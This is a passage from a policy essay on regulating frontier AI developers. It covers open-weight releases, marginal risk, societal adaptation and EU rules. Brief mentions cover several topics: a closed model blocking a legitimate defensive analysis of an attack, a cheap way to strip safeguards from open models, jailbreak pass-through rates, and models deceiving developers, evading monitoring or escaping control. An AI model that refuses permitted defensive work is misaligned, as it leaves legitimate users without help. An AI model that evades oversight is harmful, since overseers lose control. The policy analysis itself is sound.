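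The clause probably adds little legal freedom in California, where a company can already change its published framework if it gives a justification. OpenAI also covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. How often a competitor triggers the clause matters more. If the law exempts Birch, Birch can release without safeguards a model that scores 62, which gives Alder grounds to weaken its own safeguards. Duties on Birch would therefore also protect Alder's safeguards.

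### Anthropic's six-week delay

A leading developer sometimes accepts a competitive disadvantage voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety-related projects.

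Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

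The two views are compatible. Six weeks is a long delay for one product in a close race, but research continues in the meantime, and Anthropic's competitors keep working. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which Lifland estimates would matter more. If it did so throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

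Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects to delay those milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is hardly independent confirmation. They say the delay would be this short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

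The delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a reputation for caution has commercial value. It also gives some support to a doubt raised in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public, should have so much say over the pace.

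Under a relative definition, one developer's voluntary delay can also prolong another's duties. If Alder postponed its second model by six weeks, Birch would remain level with the best for four and a half months instead of three. Waiting to escape the duties would then cost Birch $4.5 million at $1 million a month, which would still be worthwhile. But releasing at once would become the better choice if each month of waiting cost more than about $1.3 million, down from $2 million.

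### Who gains from a broad definition

Critics of broad definitions say they protect the companies already at the top. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, calls audits and tests before release a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. In its proposal, OpenAI promises not to lock in today's industry structure, but Khan finds that the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or who pays, and the promise depends on both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture".

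A fixed cost does weigh more on small companies. The table shows $6 million as a share of each developer's resources.

| Developer | Share of yearly revenue | Share of three years' AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Birch | 3% | 0.4% |
| Cedar | 30% | 2% |

The cost of the duties looks ruinous for Cedar as a share of its revenue but tolerable as a share of its existing AI spending, which is the fairer comparison for a company funded by investors. That share is still 80 times Alder's, though, and an audit with no noticeable cost to Alder could delay Cedar's release by months if the few good auditors were busy with larger clients.

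Others think narrow definitions exempt the next source of harm. Governor Newsom took this view in his veto of SB 1047, as did the business groups that objected to SB 53's treatment of small developers. Even the Reason Foundation, which praises SB 53's narrow scope, accepts that the law's compute threshold will miss equally powerful models if nobody updates it.

The charge that safety duties favor incumbents is strongest against duties with a large fixed cost, such as writing a long framework or designing new tests. Governments can reduce that cost for small developers by paying for the tests, supplying a standard framework and reserving some auditors' time. The charge is a much weaker argument for letting Birch or Cedar release, without safeguards, a model that scores 62. Exempting them would help them compete with Alder, but it would leave people exposed to harm from the model.

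## Open-weight releases and developers beyond the law's reach

If a legislature gave Cedar the same duties as Alder, Cedar could carry out most of them only before it published its weights. It could never carry out some of the duties for copies on other people's computers.

### What an open-weight developer can do, and when

| Duty | Before publishing the weights | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Yes, and the results can change the release | Yes, but the results can only warn people |
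| Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Yes | Yes |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes | No longer relevant |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes | Users can undo it |
| Filter requests and watch for misuse | On its own service | On its own service only |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Only those it hears about |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only from its own service and download page |

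An open-weight developer can therefore fulfil nearly all of its duties to investigate, provided it does so early. Most duties to safeguard, however, are designed for developers that run their models themselves.

When the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the model off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, because everyone with a copy would keep it even if Moonshot closed its own service and deleted the download page.

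Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was using a downloaded copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have cut off access by closing an account.

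Because a mistake lasts longer, an open-weight developer needs better tests than a closed one. Suppose users discover a danger that Alder's tests missed after three months, and Alder fixes its model at once. Cedar's model does the same harm each month but stays dangerous for 24 months, until defenders catch up. Missing the danger is then eight times as harmful in Cedar's case, so to keep the expected harm equal, Cedar's chance of missing it has to be an eighth of Alder's:

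q(Cedar) = q(Alder) × 3/24

If a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability is acceptable for Alder, Cedar has to get down to 1.25%. For a dangerous task that the model completes in a tenth of attempts, Alder would need 22 attempts and Cedar 42. Twenty more attempts at AISI's first simulated network would cost less than $2,000 in computing. But extra attempts don't reveal what somebody else's fine-tuning will add next year, so Cedar also needs a wider safety margin below the danger threshold.

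Cedar could also publish in stages. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service eleven days before it published the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI released their hacking assessment in between. If they had found something alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, although no American or British law required it to. A law could require developers to start with a hosted release, then allow outside tests, and publish the weights last.

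Small developers might struggle to host a popular model for that long. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. A limited release to testers would need much less capacity and serve the purpose nearly as well.

### How current rules treat open weights

SB 53 makes no exception for open-weight models. It counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so a covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases weights. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, so a developer that never learns of a misuse has no deadline to meet. Meta or Nvidia would have the full duties if it released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most other open-weight developers fall below the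 compute or revenue threshold.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must meet all the duties. This limit is right, because publishing weights lets outsiders study a model but doesn't show that anyone has tested it for dangers.

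Some followers may not qualify for the open-source exemption. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence with that kind of condition is not free and open-source.

Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider (the Act's term for the party with the developer's duties) if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

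The rule spares thousands of companies that make small adaptations. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) describes one example, Harvey, a San Francisco company that trained Kimi K3 further to produce a model for lawyers. But the rule also spares people who make a model more dangerous. The House committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars. At today's chip prices, $5,000 buys about 1.6×10^22 operations. A company would have to use 10^25 operations, over 600 times as many, to become the provider of a modified version of Cedar's model.

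A better rule would also consider purpose. Anyone who removes a model's safeguards, or trains it on dangerous material, and then publishes the result would be responsible for that version, even if making it took little compute. Regulators would rarely catch anonymous offenders, but the rule would deter companies and give hosting sites a reason to take such versions down.

US federal law imposes no duty on developers of either kind of model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to new models and disclaims any intention to create a licensing system, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it provides for a 30-day review before release and covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security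 risks", neither of which it clearly defines. The White House has kept the text secret, so these details come from people briefed on the meetings.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as one for open-weight models from American companies. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for the review anyway. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told the industry that they might later extend the review to open-weight models.

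Leaving open-weight models out of the review seems backwards. If reviewers find a danger in a closed model the day after release, its developer can still add a filter. With an open-weight model, the finding can prevent much only if it comes in the 30 days before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a political reason for the exclusion in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026): the administration seems to fear a few closed American companies dominating AI more than Chinese competition. That could justify a faster or cheaper review for open-weight developers, but because the review was voluntary, excluding them did little to protect them.

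### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Kimi K3 scored close to the leading American models at a much lower price and set off a dispute over whether American companies should be allowed to use such models.

Trump administration officials considered several restrictions on Chinese AI in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). One option was to put Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign firms. Others were an official warning against the companies' models, supply-chain rules, and an executive order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these plans, but Kimi K3 revived them. Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5,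 and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had come out too recently to have had much effect. Even if the accusation were true, it would be a complaint about property, since a distilled model is no more dangerous than an equally capable one trained from scratch.

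The proposed tools also fit the problem badly. The Entity List mainly stops Americans from supplying a company, but here the company is supplying model weights to Americans. Z.ai is on the list under its other name, Zhipu, and American companies can still download its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, an outright ban on files anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce.

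The administration had a stronger case about businesses. A company that connects a model to its customers' records has good reason to worry about hidden flaws, and the House committee warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect them. This supports checking the models that businesses use, but such checks would do little about criminals, who would ignore a ban.

On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing restrictions on open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and let customers control their own data. They concede that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that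 many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses, as they do with open-source software.

They had a good example of the first point. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models that month, it asked a closed American model to analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. But this was one case, and closed developers could fix the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

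The comparison with open-source software is weaker. People install a web browser's security fix because it protects them, but an attacker can keep using an old version of an open-weight model after researchers remove a dangerous ability from the new one. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which for an open-weight model would often mean acting too late to help.

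Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but said more capable ones could be riskier than closed models because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Even so, he argued that banning US businesses from using them would achieve nothing, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and a rule that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing".

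Amodei also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a good reason not to generalise from hacking, where a defender with the same model can often fix a flaw within days.

Testing is the strongest of Amodei's proposals, but his statement doesn't specify what should happen when a model fails. A closed developer can add safeguards and still release the model. An open-weight developer that can't remove the dangerous ability has to keep the weights private, so mandatory testing would in effect ban publishing that model. Such a ban may be justified, and it is far narrower than a ban on all open-weight models, but supporters of mandatory testing should acknowledge it.

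Techdirt (2026) makes the best criticism of the distillation proposal. It argues that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a developer obtained them, punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and mainly hurts cheaper competitors. This goes slightly too far, because less distillation would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. But that benefit would be temporary, and the proposal would obviously help Anthropic's business. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly objects that Anthropic's worry about China is about which state has the capability, so it isn't a safety argument.

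Every party had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, although OpenAI also argued that Chinese advances were not a reason to oppose openness.

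The administration has put off the bans it was considering and is focusing for now on making American open models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that by September Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Neither step requires developers to test their models before publishing the weights.

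### Who else could carry the duties

If a developer is abroad or has no money, a government can place duties on companies it can reach more easily. What these companies can usefully do depends on their role.

Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, can act before most people have a copy. A law could require them to ask for test results before listing any model above a certain benchmark score, and to remove versions that someone has deliberately made dangerous. Other sites and private file-sharing would remain, so the law would slow the spread of these models without stopping it. But it would still give developers that want a large audience a reason to test their models.

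Cloud companies have more control over the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, the weights alone need

2.8×10^12 × 0.5 = 1.4×10^12 bytes

or 1,400 gigabytes of memory. That would fill about 44 of the best consumer graphics cards, so almost everyone who uses Kimi K3 needs a data centre. A cloud company that runs the model and sells access to it can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, just as Alder does. One that only rents out machines usually can't see what its customers run, and could at most check who they are.

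Based on the lags given earlier, this control by cloud companies may weaken after only about six months, once people can run an equally capable model at home. It could work for longer against prolonged hacking attacks, which may need a large model for some time.

The executive order that officials considered in 2025 went too far by requiring hosts to guarantee security. Nobody can guarantee that, so most cloud companies would have stopped hosting Chinese models, and attackers would have rented machines elsewhere. A duty to take specified precautions, such as filtering requests for help with weapons, would be more reasonable. It should apply to American open-weight models too, because the danger doesn't depend on the developer's country.

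Businesses that build on a model have a smaller role. They can test their own modifications, secure their own products and report incidents. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. It would be wasteful for each of these companies to check whether Kimi K3 can help with a biological weapon, when a government could test this once for all of them.

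Companies that build on open-weight models should at least know and disclose which model they use. The House committee points out that a company can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside another product without revealing its origin. If researchers later find a serious flaw in Cedar's model, they could use a record of who built on it to identify whom to warn.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU and a company builds it into a product there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. This closes a gap, although a small company may be unable to test a model it didn't make.

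*Regulate, Don’t Ban* proposes making access to the American market conditional on tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would treat all countries alike and give foreign developers with American customers a reason to cooperate. But it would have little effect on developers with no commercial interest in the United States, or on people who download the weights to cause harm.

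### What China asks of its developers

A developer's own government has the most power over a model's release. China already requires companies to submit AI models to its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering them to the public there. According to Just Security, the developer has to show that the model satisfies strict controls on content. Meeting those controls does not show that the model can't help with a cyberattack. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so it is unclear whether publishing weights alone would bring a developer under them. The rules do cover the public chatbots that Moonshot and its main rivals run in China.

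China's commerce ministry also discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open-source ones, in July 2026 (Nusca, 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*). The draft export controls that China published in October would ease the rules for open-source releases.

Easier rules for new open-source releases are hard to defend on safety grounds, because they loosen checks on the models that are hardest to recall. Export licensing would be a natural stage to require tests for dangerous capabilities. Amodei thinks China might agree to some testing, since an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten it too.

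### Cedar at home and abroad

If Cedar is an American company, it can publish a model that scores 62 in month 15 without any duty under the three state laws, because it used only 3×10^25 operations. The federal review doesn't cover it either. Its main legal duties come from European law, under which that much compute creates a presumption of systemic risk, so Cedar cannot rely on the open-source exemption. It could try to rebut the presumption or forbid use of the model in Europe.

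American courts could still hold Cedar liable for negligence, but Cedar couldn't pay for a catastrophe. The state laws count $1 billion of damage as catastrophic, which is 50 years of Cedar's revenue, so the threat of being sued for that much is a weak deterrent. A legislature would do better to require tests before publication and pay for them if necessary. It could also require insurance, although insurers may find the risk hard to price.

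Now suppose Cedar is based in China. American state laws still don't cover it, for the same reason as before. The EU's rules formally apply, and Cedar would have to appoint a representative there, but a fine of up to €15 million would be hard to collect from a company with no European assets. China's Cyberspace Administration would review Cedar's model if Cedar offered a chatbot to the public there, and the draft export controls might apply in a lighter form to the release of its weights.

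An American regulator could still act through the companies that distribute and run the model. If the regulator required testing at a general score of 55, Hugging Face would have to ask for results before listing Cedar's model. If Cedar refused, CAISI could run the tests itself, provided Cedar first offered the model through a hosted service, as Moonshot did. American cloud companies selling access to the model would filter dangerous requests.

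If Cedar published the weights on a Chinese site without warning, CAISI could not test them before attackers had access to them. The cloud companies' filters would still protect against misuse of their own services. But others with enough computing power could run the model without those filters, and neither the US government nor Cedar could undo the release.

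## Which duties should outlast the frontier

Once Cedar's weights are public, Birch has an obvious complaint. Anyone whom Birch's filters turn away can download an equally capable model that has none, so Birch is paying for a precaution that seems to achieve very little. The complaint rests on three premises:

1. Regulators should judge a model by the risk it adds to what already exists.
2. When equally capable models are available, one more adds little risk.
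3. A developer that adds little risk should have few duties.

If all three hold, safety duties should lapse once a capability is common.

### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

The first premise draws on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which aims to settle arguments about the dangers of open-weight models. The paper defines marginal risk as the extra risk these models pose to society compared with older technology, closed models or some other reference point. To assess it, a researcher first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and defences that would exist without open models. The researcher then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier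 studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

They tried the method on two threats. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, since attackers already had good tools for this and nobody had shown that they were using open models successfully. Photoshop had long made fake sexual images of real people possible, but open models made them much easier for people without skill to produce, so the marginal risk was considerable. A new way of doing the same harm still adds risk if it is open to many more people than the old one.

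The first premise is reasonable, since it would be silly to regulate a model for repeating what any library holds, but a finding of low marginal risk goes out of date. The low rating for software flaws was based on the assumption that defenders would still have better tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. By autumn 2026 an attacker had used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks. In biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet. OpenAI later reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

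Kapoor and colleagues also stop well short of the lapse argument. They warn that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, cover unforeseen dangers, or make the companies involved coordinate. The lack of coordination is the main problem with the other two premises.

### When one more model matters

Small additions can sum to a large one. Suppose Alder's model creates a 10% chance each year that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. Ten followers then release equally capable models. Each reaches a few more potential attackers, because it is cheaper, works better in another language or has a less watchful owner, and each on its own would create a 2% chance. If these chances are independent, the total is

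1 − 0.90 × 0.98^10 ≈ 26%

Each follower adds less than two percentage points to the danger and can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have more than doubled it.

The second premise also treats equally capable models as equal, but attackers care about what they can get a model to do. In OpenAI's tests, 8.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help got past Astra's safeguards. An equally capable model with no safeguards would let through all of them, about 12 times as many. The unguarded model's advantage to attackers shrinks if they can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, they would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once, unless OpenAI noticed and closed the account. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming a closed model is safe without checking how well its protections work. If Alder's filters are poor, an unguarded copy adds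 less risk.

Equal scores can mislead too, as Kimi K3's uneven hacking skills showed. SC Media UK quotes a similar warning about GLM-5.2, which did well at detecting flaws but might struggle with the later stages of a real break-in. A follower that cites GLM-5.2 to show that its own model's hacking ability is nothing new would have to compare the two models at every stage of a break-in, from detecting flaws onward.

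The third premise fails when every developer relies on it. Imagine three companies that sell access to equally dangerous models, none of them with filters. If one company adds filters, attackers move to the other two, so its filters appear useless. The same is true of each company. But if all three added filters, attackers would have no unfiltered model to switch to. Assessing one company at a time would therefore excuse all three, and the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when a competitor has none would speed this up. A legislature makes rules for all the companies at once, so it should consider the marginal effect of the *rule*, which may be large even when the marginal effect of each model is small.

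Cedar limits this reply, because no rule can put filters back on weights that people have already downloaded. Where an unguarded model with the same dangerous skill is public and easy to run, filters on other models protect mainly against people who lack the hardware, knowledge or patience to use it. That may still be most people, particularly when the open model needs a data centre, but this protection is a much weaker reason for expensive duties.

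### What counts as public in California and Congress

Two legislative texts contain different versions of the marginal-risk test. SB 53, in the text from AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), does not count information as a catastrophic risk if people can already find it elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", unless that other source is a foundation model. California has in effect accepted the first premise and rejected the second.

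The exclusion is narrow in other ways. It covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model carries out a cyberattack itself, even if hackers have published the method. The form of the information matters too. A hundred scientific papers that each contain one step of a procedure are probably not "substantially similar" to a model that puts the steps in order and corrects the user's mistakes.

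SB 53 doesn't settle what counts as the source when somebody posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on a website. A developer could argue that the source is the website, and a regulator could reply that it is the foundation model. This dispute will come up more often as AI writes more of the web.

The FRONTIER Act bill keeps the same exclusion almost word for word but describes the danger differently. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The equivalent clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text adds cyber weapons and refers to "assistance that is not publicly available", with no exception for help that comes from another model.

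Suppose Cedar's open-weight model gives useful help with a biological weapon. If that help then counts as "publicly available", the same help from Alder or Birch would no longer fall under the weapons clause, and they could leave it out of their safety frameworks. Cedar has no duties under the bill because it used too little compute to be a frontier developer, yet its release could remove part of every frontier developer's duties.

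This reading of the bill is open to interpretation, because the bill isn't law and no court has considered it. The ordinary meaning of "publicly available" supports the reading, since anyone can download Cedar's model. The drafters also put the limit on foundation models in one paragraph but not another, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate.

The second argument is that this reading would leave the limit with nearly no effect. The limit exists to stop developers from excusing dangerous information because another model provides it, and help with weapons is the main case where that would happen. Courts try to avoid readings that leave some of a statute's words without effect. This argument seems better, but a company's lawyers could reasonably rely on the first.

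Even on the reading that favours developers, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight would still count after the release, as would a model's escape from control. Any help from Alder's second model that goes beyond what Cedar's can give would also count. Help that a closed model reliably refuses to give isn't publicly available. Congress could remove the doubt by amending the weapons clause to include "from a source other than a foundation model", a phrase it already uses in the exclusion.

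### Adaptation as the best case for lapse

A better reason to end duties is that the same capability may do less harm later if society adapts to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given capability without changing who has it. The paper distinguishes measures that make harmful use less likely, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage if it succeeds. For an attack on a power grid, these could be international agreements to prosecute the attackers, AI tools that find and fix flaws before attackers can use them, and backup power for hospitals.

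They think this will become more necessary as training gets cheaper. A rule that applies to a fixed level of capability would reach ever smaller organisations and might one day reach individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable. But they offer adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and point out that societies can be slow to adapt. Effective measures against smoking came decades after it was widely known to kill.

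In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the gap between leaders and followers an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Trying to keep a fixed capability out of the wrong hands indefinitely would be like trying to control nuclear weapons if they needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Real nuclear controls have required treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, though uranium is at least a physical bottleneck.

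The buffer starts when somebody can clearly foresee the capability and ends when it is widely available. Toner supports better forecasting, which makes the buffer start earlier, and limited delays to open releases, which make it end later. If Alder's tests give warning four months before its first release, society has nineteen months instead of fifteen before Cedar publishes equivalent weights. Alder's duty to investigate therefore protects people from other developers' models.

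Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. She also excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control from her argument, because humanity has no experience of adapting to that. So adaptation could justify ending duties about misuse, but her argument doesn't support ending duties about loss of control.

### How fast defenders fix software

The passage of time doesn't show that anyone has adapted. The best evidence so far comes from software security, because Anthropic has published running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. A post on Openwall (2026), a computer security site, recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

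| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws with a patch doubled. Maintainers, the people who look after each piece of software, fixed about 99 flaws a month over this period. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years, even if nobody reported another flaw. The central estimate of the catch-up lag is about six months.

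The real position could be somewhat better than the table shows. Some reports went to maintainers without an outside check and may be mistaken, many were recent, and maintainers may have fixed the most dangerous flaws first. It could also be worse, because the table leaves out flaws that Anthropic hadn't yet reported. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Someone with an equally good model could presumably find many of the others.

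VulnCheck, a security company, reached a harsher assessment using this larger kind of total. Five months into the project, it counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. VulnCheck's total is more useful for judging whether society has adapted, because attackers don't wait for a flaw to be reviewed and reported. But it includes unconfirmed findings, and no sensible programme would fix all of those first.

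A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Just Security puts the usual delay at weeks to months. Some of this delay is prudent, because a bad update can do a lot of damage, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Lawfare explains that both developers and system administrators have to test for such problems, and that AI has so far made flaws much easier to find than to fix. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up, according to Aspen Digital.

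Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. If everything went to schedule, a six-month lag would be just about enough for a flaw found on the first day, with three months to write the patch and three to install it. The backlog shows that most fixes are behind schedule.

A regulator could test adaptation directly by repeating the original attack on current systems. Say a model scoring 62 could break into 40 of 100 typical hospital networks at month 0. If the same model could break into only 2 of them at month 30, the capability would be much less dangerous, whoever had it. The tester would need to use the best tools available at month 30, since people learn to get more out of old models. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos used a harness, which is software that organises the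 models' work, to reproduce findings from Mythos Preview with older models that anyone could buy.

The result would also need an expiry date. New software brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep up their work.

### Why biology is different

The same repeat test is impossible in biology, because nobody can release a pathogen to see whether the defences hold. A regulator would have to rely on indirect measures, and Toner's suggestions for preparation provide some candidates: how thoroughly companies that make DNA to order screen requests, how soon monitoring would detect an unusual outbreak, how much protective equipment is in stock, and how quickly factories could produce a new vaccine. Toner offers the suggestions as a sketch and disclaims expertise in the field.

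These measures show effort more than success. A country could screen 95% of DNA orders and still be exposed if attackers learn which companies handle the other 5%. The defences also take longer to build than software fixes, which cost almost nothing to copy. Each dose of vaccine has to be made and given to somebody.

Ending a duty too early is also more dangerous for biological weapons than for hacking. If a regulator ends a hacking duty too early, break-ins will probably rise, but most would be limited, and the regulator can bring the duty back. A single successful attack with a contagious pathogen could kill a great many people before anyone reconsidered. It would therefore make sense to consider ending some hacking duties within a few years, if repeat tests support it, and to keep duties on biological weapons for as long as models can help with them and no broad defence exists.

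### Finding out and keeping safe

Adaptation does little to settle which developer should do what in the meantime. Separating duties to investigate from duties to safeguard helps answer that question, because repetition affects them very differently.

Investigation produces knowledge that followers can reuse. The heaviest duties to investigate therefore suit whoever is first.

A safeguard works only on the model it is attached to. Alder's filters don't screen requests sent to Birch, so every developer that offers the capability should have safeguards, whether it was the first or the tenth to offer it. If Alder stops selling its first model and deletes the weights, it no longer needs filters for that model, regardless of the model's age.

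Every developer has to keep doing some investigation of its own models and safeguards. Whether a model deceives its developer or tries to evade monitoring may depend on details of its training that differ between models with the same score, so good results for Alder's model are weak evidence about Birch's. They are also weak evidence about whether Birch's filters have a bug or its security has a weakness.

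### Europe's lighter route for similar models

The EU's Code of Practice already reduces some duties for models that resemble earlier ones. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, for each risk separately. The reference model must normally have passed the Code's full assessment, with a report sent to the AI Office, but models already on the market when the Code was published can also qualify.

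The company then has to show three things about the new model. First, the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of the particular risk, apart from increases too small to matter. Third, the two models must have no known differences, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk, so a follower whose model lacks filters can't pass by comparing it with a leader's model that has them.

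If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't need to have outsiders evaluate it for that risk before release or give independent evaluators free access to it afterwards. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the report update otherwise due at least every six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer need not publish summaries of its framework and report. The developer must still identify risks, run its own tests, maintain safeguards and report incidents. The Code is right to relax mostly duties to investigate, rather than duties to maintain safeguards or report incidents.

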